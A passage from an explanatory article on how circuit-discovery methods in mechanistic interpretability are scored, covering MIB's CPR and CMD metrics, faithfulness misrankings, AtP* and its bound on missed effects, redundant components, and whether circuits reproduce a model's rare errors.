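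Higher is better for the circuit performance ratio (CPR), while zero is best for the circuit-model distance (CMD). The two scores differ because some components work against the behaviour. In the Mary-and-John task, several heads make the model less likely to give the right name. A circuit that leaves them out prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, so its faithfulness is above 1. Faithfulness above 1 raises CPR but also moves CMD away from zero. If one method's circuits had a faithfulness of 1 at every size and another's had a faithfulness of 2, the second method would have twice the CPR, but the first would have a CMD of zero.

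Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm. Someone looking for dangerous behaviour might need both, because a component that suppresses a harmful answer matters to safety, but a search guided by CPR can raise its score by dropping it.

Both areas give most of their weight to large circuits. The share of edges is measured on a linear scale, so the range from half the edges to all of them makes up half of each score. Random circuits typically get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75, the same scores as a method whose circuits did nothing until they contained half the model's edges and then improved steadily. A method whose circuits were useless up to 1% of the edges and perfect from 2% would have a CMD of about 0.015, close to the best in the benchmark. In GPT-2 small, 1% is already about 325 edges,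 so these scores depend little on circuits small enough that a person might be able to read them.

MIB goes back to counting edges for its one model with a known circuit, an InterpBench-style model that performs the Mary-and-John task. It scores each method on that model by the area under the ROC curve for the method's edges. This table compares that score with CMD on the same task in two ordinary models.

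| Method | Known circuit, area under ROC curve (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact test of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, signals from other inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average signals | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
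| EAP-IG, blending internal signals | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact testing had the best CMD on GPT-2 small, but on the known circuit it did worse than random, ranking a true edge above a false one only 28% of the time. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they gave this slow method too few examples. They add that the effects of ablating edges one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. Using average signals made attribution patching slightly better on the known circuit and much worse on GPT-2 small. The GPT-2 small result partly reflects the test, which replaces signals with those from other inputs and so favours methods that do the same.

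Only one model in the table has an answer key, so counts and effects may not disagree this much in general. But a method's rank on one score is a poor predictor of its rank on the other.

### Which method wins

Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG did best on average on both CPR and CMD across all the tasks and models. Plain attribution patching was also competitive, as were a variant of EAP-IG and a method that learns which edges to keep. Methods that selected whole components did poorly because MIB counts a component as all of its outgoing edges. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, so even the largest was small compared with today's leading systems.

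A competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. A team that averaged several existing methods had the strongest CPR scores, and a different team had especially strong CMD scores. There was no overall winner, because the best method depended on the metric.

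Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that a technique that improves CPR can make CMD worse. Some edges seemed to help the behaviour in one sample of the data and harm it in another, including 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. Filtering out the inconsistent edges improved CPR on all six combinations of model and task, but on Qwen-2.5's version of the Mary-and-John task it made CMD about eleven times worse, from 0.025 to 0.285. The team therefore submitted one combination of techniques for each score. Most of the gains on the test data were small.

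Nikankin and colleagues also replaced the usual step-by-step selection of edges with an exact optimizer, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total edge score. The optimizer was much better at maximizing this total, but the circuits it found were hardly more faithful. They attribute this to errors in the edge scores. Another possible reason is that the edges' effects don't add up, as when two mechanisms can each produce the same dangerous behaviour.

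Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, studied one way in which the effects of separate ablations fail to add up to their joint effect. An attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among positions in the text. If two positions carry the same information and each gets half the attention, ablating the attention score for either one shifts attention to the other, and the output doesn't change unless both are ablated. The researchers compare this to a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot at once. Stopping either soldier alone would not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither is responsible. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined.

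The GIM method changes how the gradient is computed so that it approximates ablating several attention scores together. Its average CPR on MIB was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG. On CMD, it was about as good as EAP-IG, perhaps because its main strength is telling helpful components from harmful ones. A component's effect weight therefore depends on what else the researcher ablates at the same time.

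EAP-IG can also perform worse than the older ACDC. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits from ACDC kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy in models with more than 160 million parameters, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2–15%. This comparison took the highest-ranked edges, which may not connect to one another. MIB's procedure can build a connected circuit, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

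Some researchers now combine several scores. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, evaluates circuits in six ways because a change in the ablation method can reverse a ranking based on faithfulness alone. It also does not report faithfulness when the full and corrupted scores are nearly equal, since dividing by their near-zero difference would give a meaningless result. *MechRL* (2026) trains a program to find circuits by rewarding it for faithfulness, so the program might learn to exploit the score. To check for this, *MechRL* counts how many components from published human analyses the circuit contains. Those analyses weren't optimized for the reward, so finding the same components is some evidence that the circuit is genuine.

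Another remedy is to ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting score completeness, although lower is better. If the circuit contains everything that produces the behaviour, the model should lose the behaviour and the score should be close to zero. Completeness can reveal a backup mechanism that faithfulness misses, since a circuit may work well alone even when the rest of the model can also produce the behaviour. On subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Neither measure bounds how large an undiscovered effect could be on other inputs.

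### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Faithfulness can be measured without an answer key, but researchers still have to check that better circuits score higher. Geng and colleagues tested this on four tasks in pretrained models, including Mary-and-John and Greater-Than, and on ten InterpBench models. They compared only circuits of the same size, so neither could gain by keeping more of the model. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts by how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's. They measured behaviour on another 100 by how often the circuit's answer matched the full model's, including its mistakes. For Greater-Than, they instead checked whether the year was valid. A pair is misranked if the circuit with higher faithfulness does worse on behaviour.

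They first generated circuits by swapping randomly chosen edges or heads in a known circuit for others from outside it. No search was involved, so any misranking came from the score. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, as is usual, faithfulness misranked 4.4–7.8% of pairs in the pretrained models. When the signals were set to zero, it misranked more than half the pairs on Greater-Than. In one InterpBench model, faithfulness with zeros ranked an edited circuit above the known one in 71.7% of comparisons. In those cases, the edited circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

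They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task, for 1,680 runs in total, and compared each method's circuits with one another. Edge-SP, the only method not yet described, learns an adjustable mask over the edges. These are the results for the pretrained models.

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked, signals from other inputs | Average loss in behaviour when misranked | Pairs misranked, zeros |
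|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 42.9% |
| Attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 44.1% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 39.9% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 37.6% |

EAP-IG, the leading method in MIB's original ranking, has the highest rate, but its circuits still averaged 98.07% on Mary-and-John and 99.70% on Greater-Than. The score was therefore often used to choose between circuits that were almost equally good. Most of the losses in the first comparison are also small. Each test prompt was run with three different replacement inputs, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one point is three answers out of 300. Some of the reversals are probably noise. The results are a good reason to distrust small differences in faithfulness, but weaker evidence that researchers usually end up with a much worse circuit.

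Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to context distortion, their term for how ablation changes the conditions in which a circuit runs. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a loss of at least half a point. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the full model's signals on some of the excluded edges. For each pair, they tried restoring up to 50 different sets of signals, then checked any success on prompts they hadn't used in the search.

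This reversed the wrong preference in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded edges, typically 17 edges, was enough. The experiment is strong evidence that the replacement signals can cause a misranking. It doesn't show how many other misrankings they cause, because the researchers chose persistent cases and searched for a restoration that would correct each one.

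Geng and colleagues' measure of behaviour has limits too. It also runs each circuit with signals from other inputs, so it shares some of the distortion it is supposed to detect. This choice makes scores based on zeros look worse, partly because they use a different ablation method from the measure of behaviour. A circuit can also give the same answers as the model through a different mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not a failure to identify the true mechanism. They also don't offer the restored signals as a better score, because those signals might supply information that the circuit couldn't compute for itself.

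### Faithfulness as an effect weight

Subtracting faithfulness from 1 makes it easier to see what the score weights:

1 − faithfulness = (m(N) − m(C)) / (m(N) − m(empty))

Faithfulness is one minus the ratio of two average effects, that of ablating everything outside the circuit and that of ablating the whole model. A faithfulness of 90% therefore means that the omitted parts together account for 10% of the total effect. If the effects of individual components added up, faithfulness would equal recall weighted by effect. But they don't add up, and some are negative, so faithfulness, unlike recall, can exceed 1.

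The formula does not measure harm. Its only quantity is m, a score the researcher chooses, averaged over inputs the researcher also chooses. A faithfulness of 90% means the same thing whether m is the margin for "Mary" or the probability that the model reveals a password. Because m is an average, faithfulness can also be high even if the circuit fails on the few inputs where the model itself goes wrong.

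Benchmarks return to equal weighting when they combine tasks. Edin and colleagues report an average CPR of 2.13 for GIM, which is an unweighted mean over 11 combinations of model and task. Four of these are the Mary-and-John task in different models, so that task gets more than a third of the weight. If one of the 11 were a task about leaking passwords, a method could go from perfect faithfulness to none on it, at every circuit size below the full model, and lose about 1 point of CPR on that task. It could offset this loss in the average by finding circuits that exaggerate the preference for "Mary", as GIM's circuits already do in Gemma-2, where its CPR is 3.54.

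## Can a search bound the size of what it missed?

Attribution patching is fast because it estimates each component's effect instead of testing it directly, but a bad estimate can make an important component look negligible. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) designed an improved version, AtP*, to address this problem. They also devised a statistical test that puts an upper limit on the effect of anything the search missed.

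### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

AtP* searches for the components with the largest true effects, meaning those that change the model's loss the most when their value is replaced with one from another prompt. Kramár and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the text, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives 2.7 billion components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Testing them all would take 2.7 billion runs, compared with three passes for attribution patching.

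Researchers can then test components directly, starting with the largest estimate. This step, called verification, exposes a false alarm in one run. But a component whose estimate is far too low will be far down the list, and the only sure way to find it is to test everything above it, which is the work the estimates were meant to avoid. Kramár and colleagues therefore concentrated on misses and did not measure how common false alarms were. They still considered false alarms a problem, because too many slow down verification, and a researcher with a limited number of runs may never reach the component that matters.

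### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

One cause of misses is the flat-curve problem that EAP-IG also addresses. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention. In an invented example, a head gives 99.9% of its attention to one position, and replacing the key there would cut this to 5%. The softmax curve is almost flat near 100%, so the gradient predicts a fall of less than one percentage point, when the actual fall would be about 95 points.

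AtP* fixes this by recalculating the attention shares exactly with the replaced query or key. It uses the gradient only to estimate how the new shares affect the rest of the model. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

A search can also miss a component when its effects cancel. A component can affect the output directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. If attribution patching overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it estimates the total as 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

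The repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer. On a single prompt, the new estimate is

estimated effect = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_L|) / (L − 1)

where e₁ is the estimate with layer 1 blocked, and so on. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. In a model with 12 layers, suppose that the whole indirect effect in the example passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The estimate is 11/11 = 1. It matches the true effect here by luck, but it only has to be large enough for verification to reach the component.

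Kramár and colleagues checked this explanation on the three worst neuron misses that GradDrop corrected in one test on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. For two of the neurons, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its estimate must have been wrong for another reason, perhaps because several indirect effects cancelled one another.

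### The cost of verified recall

Kramár and colleagues compare methods by the number of runs needed for verified recall of the K components with the largest true effects. This includes the runs needed to compute the estimates and then to verify components down the ranked list until all K have been found. Suppose that nine of the ten largest are among the top 20 estimates and the tenth is ranked 5,000th. Ordinary recall is 90% after 20 checks, but finding all ten takes 5,000. A missed component therefore adds more checks the lower its estimate ranks.

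To summarize a method in one number, they divide its cost at each K by the cost of a perfect ordering, which is K, and take a weighted geometric mean:

relative cost = exp( Σ (1/K) · ln(cost of top K / K) / Σ (1/K) )

Weighting each rank K by 1/K gives roughly the same total influence to the top 10, the next 90 and the next 900. Ranking the largest component far too low raises the cost at every K, while doing the same to the hundredth largest raises it only from K = 100 on, which is about 31% of the total weight if K runs to 1,000. This is a form of effect weight, but it depends on the order of the effects and not on their size, so the largest component gets the same weight whether its effect is 1% or 1,000 times greater than the next one's.

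On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the largest effects with less compute than the alternatives, including testing components in random order or in blocks. AtP* usually did even better on single prompts. GradDrop helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another. For averages over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend using only the attention repair for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

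Zhang and Wang (2026) conclude in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that local repairs such as those in AtP* are incomplete. They trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a changed signal. In their measurements, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the individual component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This criticism fits the attention repair better than GradDrop, which doesn't rely on local curvature. They also left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works on different units.

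One proposed remedy is to estimate the curvature and flag components for which it is large relative to the attribution patching estimate. One attention head in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest effect on the Mary-and-John task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. This check flagged the head, and correcting for curvature moved it up to 12th. On a Pythia model, a recommended threshold caught 89% of the badly wrong estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had badly wrong estimates.

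Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested AtP* on neurons in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2. With 256 direct checks per layer, GradDrop's ranking reduced the relative error on the Mary-and-John task only from 1.292% to 1.286%. Their own method uses 64 of those checks on a representative sample and shifts all the unchecked estimates by the sample's median error, which reduced the relative error to 0.952%. But average error is a poor test of a method designed to avoid large misses. In another of their experiments, a technique cut the average error by 11% while recall of the ten largest effects fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. In the GradDrop test, plain verification already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so GradDrop could improve little.

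### An upper bound on the largest miss

Even a good ranking can't guarantee that the search missed nothing large. Kramár and colleagues use a diagnostic to look for evidence about the components that AtP* ranked low, without testing each one separately.

1. Set aside the components with the largest AtP* estimates, such as the top 1,024.
2. Pick a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability p, such as 1%. Ablate the whole subset at once and record the change in loss.
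3. Repeat this many times with new subsets and, if there are several, new prompts.
4. For each component, take the average change in the runs that ablated it and subtract the average in the runs that didn't. The other components are equally likely to appear in both groups, so the difference estimates this component's own effect.
5. Choose a threshold θ and test the hypothesis that the component's effect is at least θ. The test statistic is t = (θ − |difference|) / standard error, and a large t is evidence that the effect is smaller than θ.
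6. Find the lowest θ at which the test rejects this hypothesis for every component. That is the upper bound.

For example, suppose 10,000 runs ablate one component about 100 times. The average change in loss is 0.52 when the component is ablated and 0.50 when it isn't, and the standard error of the difference is 0.01. At 99% confidence, the upper limit for this component is about 0.02 + 2.4 × 0.01 = 0.044. If no other component has a higher limit, 0.044 is the bound for the entire remainder. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error and, if the averages stayed the same, lower the bound to about 0.032.

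Running thousands of statistical tests usually requires a correction for those that succeed by chance. The diagnostic doesn't need this correction because every component has to pass. If one of them has an effect above θ, the bound is wrong only if that component passes its test, which should happen at most 1% of the time.

In a single-prompt test on Pythia-12B that contained a large miss, the bound fell to the size of that miss fairly early. Where there was no large miss, it kept falling as the researchers added runs. Across many prompts, the diagnostic took much less compute than verifying 1,024 components on each prompt.

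A recall of 95% gives no information about the other 5%, which could include the most important component in the model. With the bound, a researcher can state with 99% confidence that no component outside the list changes the loss by more than 0.044. Computing the bound also requires no answer key. However, it doesn't limit how many components were missed, so the search could have missed a thousand that each change the loss by 0.04.

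*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), from outside interpretability, bounds the total amount a search missed by auditing a sample of what it excluded. This requires someone who can label each sampled item as relevant or not. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a decision to include or exclude a component would survive small changes to the dataset. A method could meet this guarantee and still leave out the same important component every time.

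The diagnostic's guarantee depends on its assumptions. The main one is that the effects of components roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues show what happens if pairs of components interact, meaning that ablating both changes the loss by more or less than the sum of their separate effects:

expected difference = own effect + p × (sum of its interactions with other components)

A component with an effect of 1 and interactions that sum to −100 would have an expected difference of zero at p = 1%, so the bound could be too low. The t-test also assumes that the measurements are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found that they usually were, but suggest that a bootstrap test, which resamples the data instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable.

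Even if the assumptions hold, the bound applies only to the average effect over the chosen prompts and, like faithfulness, it doesn't measure harm. That average can hide components like the few Kramár and colleagues saw that responded to only one particular name.

### Components that hide one another

The bound covers one component at a time, so it misses the joint effect of redundant components, as in the firing-squad comparison. If ablating either of two components alone leaves the loss unchanged but ablating both changes it by 10, each has a true effect of zero by Kramár and colleagues' definition. Even a perfect search would leave both out, and neither verified recall nor the bound would count this as an error.

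The random subsets contain a weak signal of the pair's effect. With p = 1%, a run that ablates one member of the pair has a 1% chance of also ablating the other, so the formula gives an expected difference of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. A larger p would strengthen this signal but disrupt more of the model, and Kramár and colleagues found that values above 3% gave worse estimates.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) compares such a pair to an OR gate, which is on if either input is on. A circuit needs only one input from each OR gate to be faithful, but a complete account needs all of them. Methods that corrupt one signal at a time can't fully recover these gates. The compute needed to test combinations grows quickly with their size. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks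 for groups of components that a circuit can't work without, limited the groups to three components in its experiments.

Ablating the main components first takes less compute. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this, then ranks the other components by how much their effects have grown, which separates dormant backups from irrelevant components. The method recovered the known backup heads on the Mary-and-John task and also worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. It needs a known set of main components to start from, so it can find the backups for a mechanism that an auditor has already discovered, but not a pair that has been hidden from the start.

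*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites earlier research that attributes part of the recovery after an ablation to layer normalization rather than backups. Layer normalization rescales the model's signals and can amplify those that remain after the ablation.

Redundancy also makes it hard to say what a complete answer would contain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports repeated runs of ACDC on a task in which the model has to copy a word from earlier in the text. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits found from different samples of the same kind of input shared on average 38.5% of their combined edges. If the two are the same size, about 56% of each circuit's edges also appear in the other, so using one as the answer key would give the other a recall of about 56%, even though tests indicated that they carry out the same computation.

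The researchers' explanation is that the model can do without many edges individually because the signal can take another route. ACDC removes edges one by one, so small differences in the inputs can decide which route it keeps. An edge's absence from a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the edge does nothing. But when the researchers corrupted only the edges in each circuit, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. This suggests that the model had alternative routes for parts of the copying mechanism, but not a complete second mechanism.

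### When a false alarm is expensive

Kramár and colleagues could tolerate false alarms because one run shows whether a component has a large effect. Many interpretability claims are harder to check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests.

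Méloux and colleagues gave the language model BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing, and recorded its internal activity on 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in this activity were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a simple classifier trained on this activity, also predicted this better than chance. Random weights still pass on some information about the words in a sentence, and the probe can learn to use it.

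They propose comparing each finding with the results of the same analysis on randomized copies of the model. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

In a larger test with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat random guessing at sentiment, but none did significantly better than probes on 20 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21 (about 4.8%), so the trained model has to beat every copy to pass at the usual 5% level. Some of the findings that fail this test may therefore be real.

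These experiments used correlations and probes, so they don't show that verification by ablation fails. If ablating a component in a random network changes the output, that effect is real, but people may infer too much from it. Méloux and colleagues point out that an intervention establishes a component's effect, but because networks can have redundant pathways, a large effect doesn't prove that the mechanism is located there. One more run of the model can show that a neuron changes the answer, which isn't enough to confirm a report that the neuron is part of a mechanism for deception.

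## Can a high average score hide the behaviour that matters?

Suppose a model reveals a stored password on 1 input in 10,000. A circuit that omits the mechanism behind the leak but otherwise matches the model agrees with it on 99.99% of inputs. In a test on 1,000 random inputs, the circuit has a 90% chance of a perfect score. A researcher would need about 30,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once.

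Ordinary mistakes are convenient for studying this problem because a good model makes few of them on an easy task, and researchers can recognise them without planting anything in the model.

### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. For each prompt they fixed a list of possible answers and took the one with the highest score as the choice. In the Mary-and-John task, the list contains only the two names. They then computed two rates:

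correct agreement = share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives

error agreement = share of the model's wrong answers that the circuit also gives

For example, GPT-2 small wrongly predicts Courtney as the recipient in a sentence where Sara and Courtney went to the hospital and Courtney gave a bone to someone. A circuit that correctly predicts Sara loses a point because it doesn't reproduce the model's error.

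GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A hypothetical circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time and reproduce none of its errors. Zhang and colleagues found that real circuits did little better. They tested the published 26-head circuit and circuits from three automatic methods, including Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep. They replaced the signals outside each circuit with either averages over similar sentences or signals from one such sentence.

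| Circuit | Faithfulness, average signals | Correct agreement, average signals | Error agreement, average signals | Correct agreement, one other input | Error agreement, one other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
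| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

The published circuit has a faithfulness close to the ideal value of 1 but misses about 85% of the errors. The EAP-IG circuit does best, but it contains a fifth of the model's edges. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the missing signals with constants trained to bring each circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. Correct agreement then rose above 99% for all four circuits, while error agreement ranged from 8.1% to 44.0%.

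The three automatic methods chose edges by how well the circuit matched the model's full output, so they did not specifically favour circuits that gave the right answer. But only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used for discovery were errors, so errors had about 1% of the weight.

The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce them less often than right answers. Gemma-2 gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the discovery examples in a set of difficult science questions from MIB, yet a circuit with 1% of its edges reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. This gap doesn't always appear. In the Docstring task, where the tested model errs on about 35% of prompts, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the right answers when the replacement signals were averages.

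Another possible explanation is that models make most of their mistakes on close decisions, which a small disturbance can reverse. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a right answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. On one set of science questions, a Llama-3.1 circuit reproduced 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of the errors. It reproduced only 46.7% of the matched right answers, so close decisions accounted for the whole gap there. On an easier set, Gemma-2 circuits of several sizes still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching. In the Mary-and-John task, matching hardly narrowed the gap for the published circuit, which still reproduced 94.9% of the right answers and 14.8% of the errors with average signals.

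### Giving errors half the weight

An obvious remedy is to make errors count for more during the search. Zhang and colleagues tried this with ACDC on the Mary-and-John task. ACDC removes an edge if doing so barely increases the average divergence from the model's output. They changed this average so that errors made up half the weight. If the mix of prompts was the same as in their main discovery set, each error counted about 95 times as much as a right answer. In another version, they weighted every prompt equally but ran the search on 500 errors and 500 right answers.

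| Discovery prompts | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 98.7% | 9.3% |
| Half the weight on errors | 91.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 errors and 500 right answers | 91.4% | 44.2% |

Weighting quadrupled the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced, so the weights clearly affected which edges ACDC kept. But right answers are much more common than errors, so these rates imply that on the 100,000 test prompts the new circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers. Overall agreement with the model would fall from about 97.9% to 90.5%. The new circuit is better only if reproducing an error is worth more than about 31 times as much as reproducing a right answer. Someone who gives the two groups equal total weight, as the search did, would judge it better, because its average agreement across the two groups is 64% instead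 of 54%.

The version with 500 errors did slightly better on both rates than the weighted one. This may be because a larger variety of errors gives the search more information than extra weight on a few, but the change also altered the mix of prompts in other ways. The result is a discouraging hint for auditors, who may have few examples of the behaviour they are worried about and cannot use weighting if they have none.

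This experiment is the nearest thing to a trial of severity weights in circuit discovery, but a model's mistakes are not the same as harms. A model can do harm by giving an accurate answer, such as an explanation of how to make a weapon, and this definition would count that as a success. Every error also received the same weight. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a search favours a rare class of outputs. Testing whether the same approach works for dangerous outputs would take a different experiment.

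### Restoring the missing heads

Higher error agreement doesn't always mean that a circuit explains the errors better. Zhang and colleagues also tried taking the replacement signals from prompts on which the model made mistakes. Error agreement rose, but they could get it at least as high by leaving the circuit unchanged and adding a constant to the output score of the repeated name. The constant makes the circuit choose the wrong name more often without explaining why the model chose it.

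Adding components to the circuit worked much better. Starting from the published circuit, the researchers searched for attention heads to restore at particular positions in the sentence. The search rewarded error agreement and penalised any drop in correct agreement of more than half a percentage point. The final circuit added 63 combinations of head and position to the original 26 heads.

On 26,000 prompts that the search had not used, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors and 106 fewer of its right answers, so it did better even when every prompt counted equally. Random additions with the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. A constant shift that lowered correct agreement by the same amount reproduced only 20.4%, so a general bias towards the repeated name can't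 account for most of the improvement. In a further check on 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, which was above the limit set for the search.

This was a far better trade-off than reweighting gave. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because one pruned edges from the whole model and the other added heads to an existing circuit, making it much larger. Still, the second result shows that a circuit can improve on rare outputs without getting much worse on common ones.

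The researchers then traced how the restored heads produce the 137 recovered errors. The published explanation of the circuit involves only the names, but the object being given also mattered. When the researchers replaced the information from the object word with information from "snack", the circuit chose the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. Much of this influence runs through heads already in the published circuit, which normally steer attention away from the repeated name. When the researchers held the outputs of those heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. As with the Latin trigger, an investigator could find the right heads and still miss the input that makes them produce errors.

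### Scoring a circuit by its worst inputs

Researchers can look at the inputs on which a circuit does worst instead of changing the weights in an average, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proposed in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024). They tested three published circuits by measuring the KL divergence between each circuit's outputs and the full model's for a million pairs of inputs. In each pair, one input was the prompt and the other supplied the replacement signals. In the matched version of the test, the two inputs resembled each other as they had in the original research, for example by mentioning the same place and object. In the mixed version, any input could supply the signals for any other.

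| Circuit | Matched pairs, average | Matched pairs, 99th percentile | Matched pairs, worst | Mixed pairs, average | Mixed pairs, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |

The matched results are the fairer test because mixed pairs disturb signals that the original researchers left intact. On average, the Mary-and-John circuit does more than twice as well as the Docstring circuit, but their worst cases are almost equally bad. The Greater-Than circuit performs well even on its ten worst matched inputs, where its most likely answers are all valid years.

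The inputs on which the circuit matches the model worst look harmless. In one, Stephen and Jacob have a lot of fun at the house, and Jacob gives someone a necklace. The model correctly chooses Stephen, but the circuit confidently chooses Jacob. Seven of the ten worst inputs involve a kiss or a necklace, two of the dataset's eight objects. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. Romance can't be the whole explanation, because basketballs also appear in the lists of worst inputs. The pattern does fit later evidence that the object word affects which name the model chooses.

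A worst-case score is an extreme form of weighting that gives all the weight to one input. It is good at exposing gaps in an explanation, but it ranks inputs by how far the circuit departs from the model, not by how much harm the model would do. It also covers only the inputs in the sample. The researchers derived a formula for how far a sample can be trusted. With 1,049 random inputs, the value at the sample's 99.5th percentile has a 95% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This limits the divergence on 99% of inputs but not on the remaining 1%, which could include a password leak on 1 input in 10,000.

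### When the metric causes the failure

Some bad scores on individual inputs are misleading. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied circuits that look faithful on average but score very badly on a few inputs. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's, so it can become very large when the full model's effect is close to zero. Suppose that changing the input moves the model's score by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05. The difference is only 0.04, but the faithfulness is 5. If the two effects are 0.8 and 0.5, the difference is more than seven times as large, but the faithfulness is 0.63, which is much closer to the ideal of 1.

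In GPT-2 small and a Pythia model, Wu and colleagues found that the inputs with the most extreme scores tended to be those on which the full model's effect was tiny. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be largest where the model's effect was large. On one input, a circuit of 31 edges was off by 0.27 on their scale, where zero is perfect, and a larger circuit was off by about 80. They conclude that this kind of variation is mostly harmless.

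One solution is to limit how bad a score can be. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for a circuit that explains the answer to a single question, so they can't rely on averaging to smooth out extreme values. Their measure is

normalized deviation faithfulness = 1 − min( |M(q) − C(q)| / |M(q) − M(q′)|, 1 )

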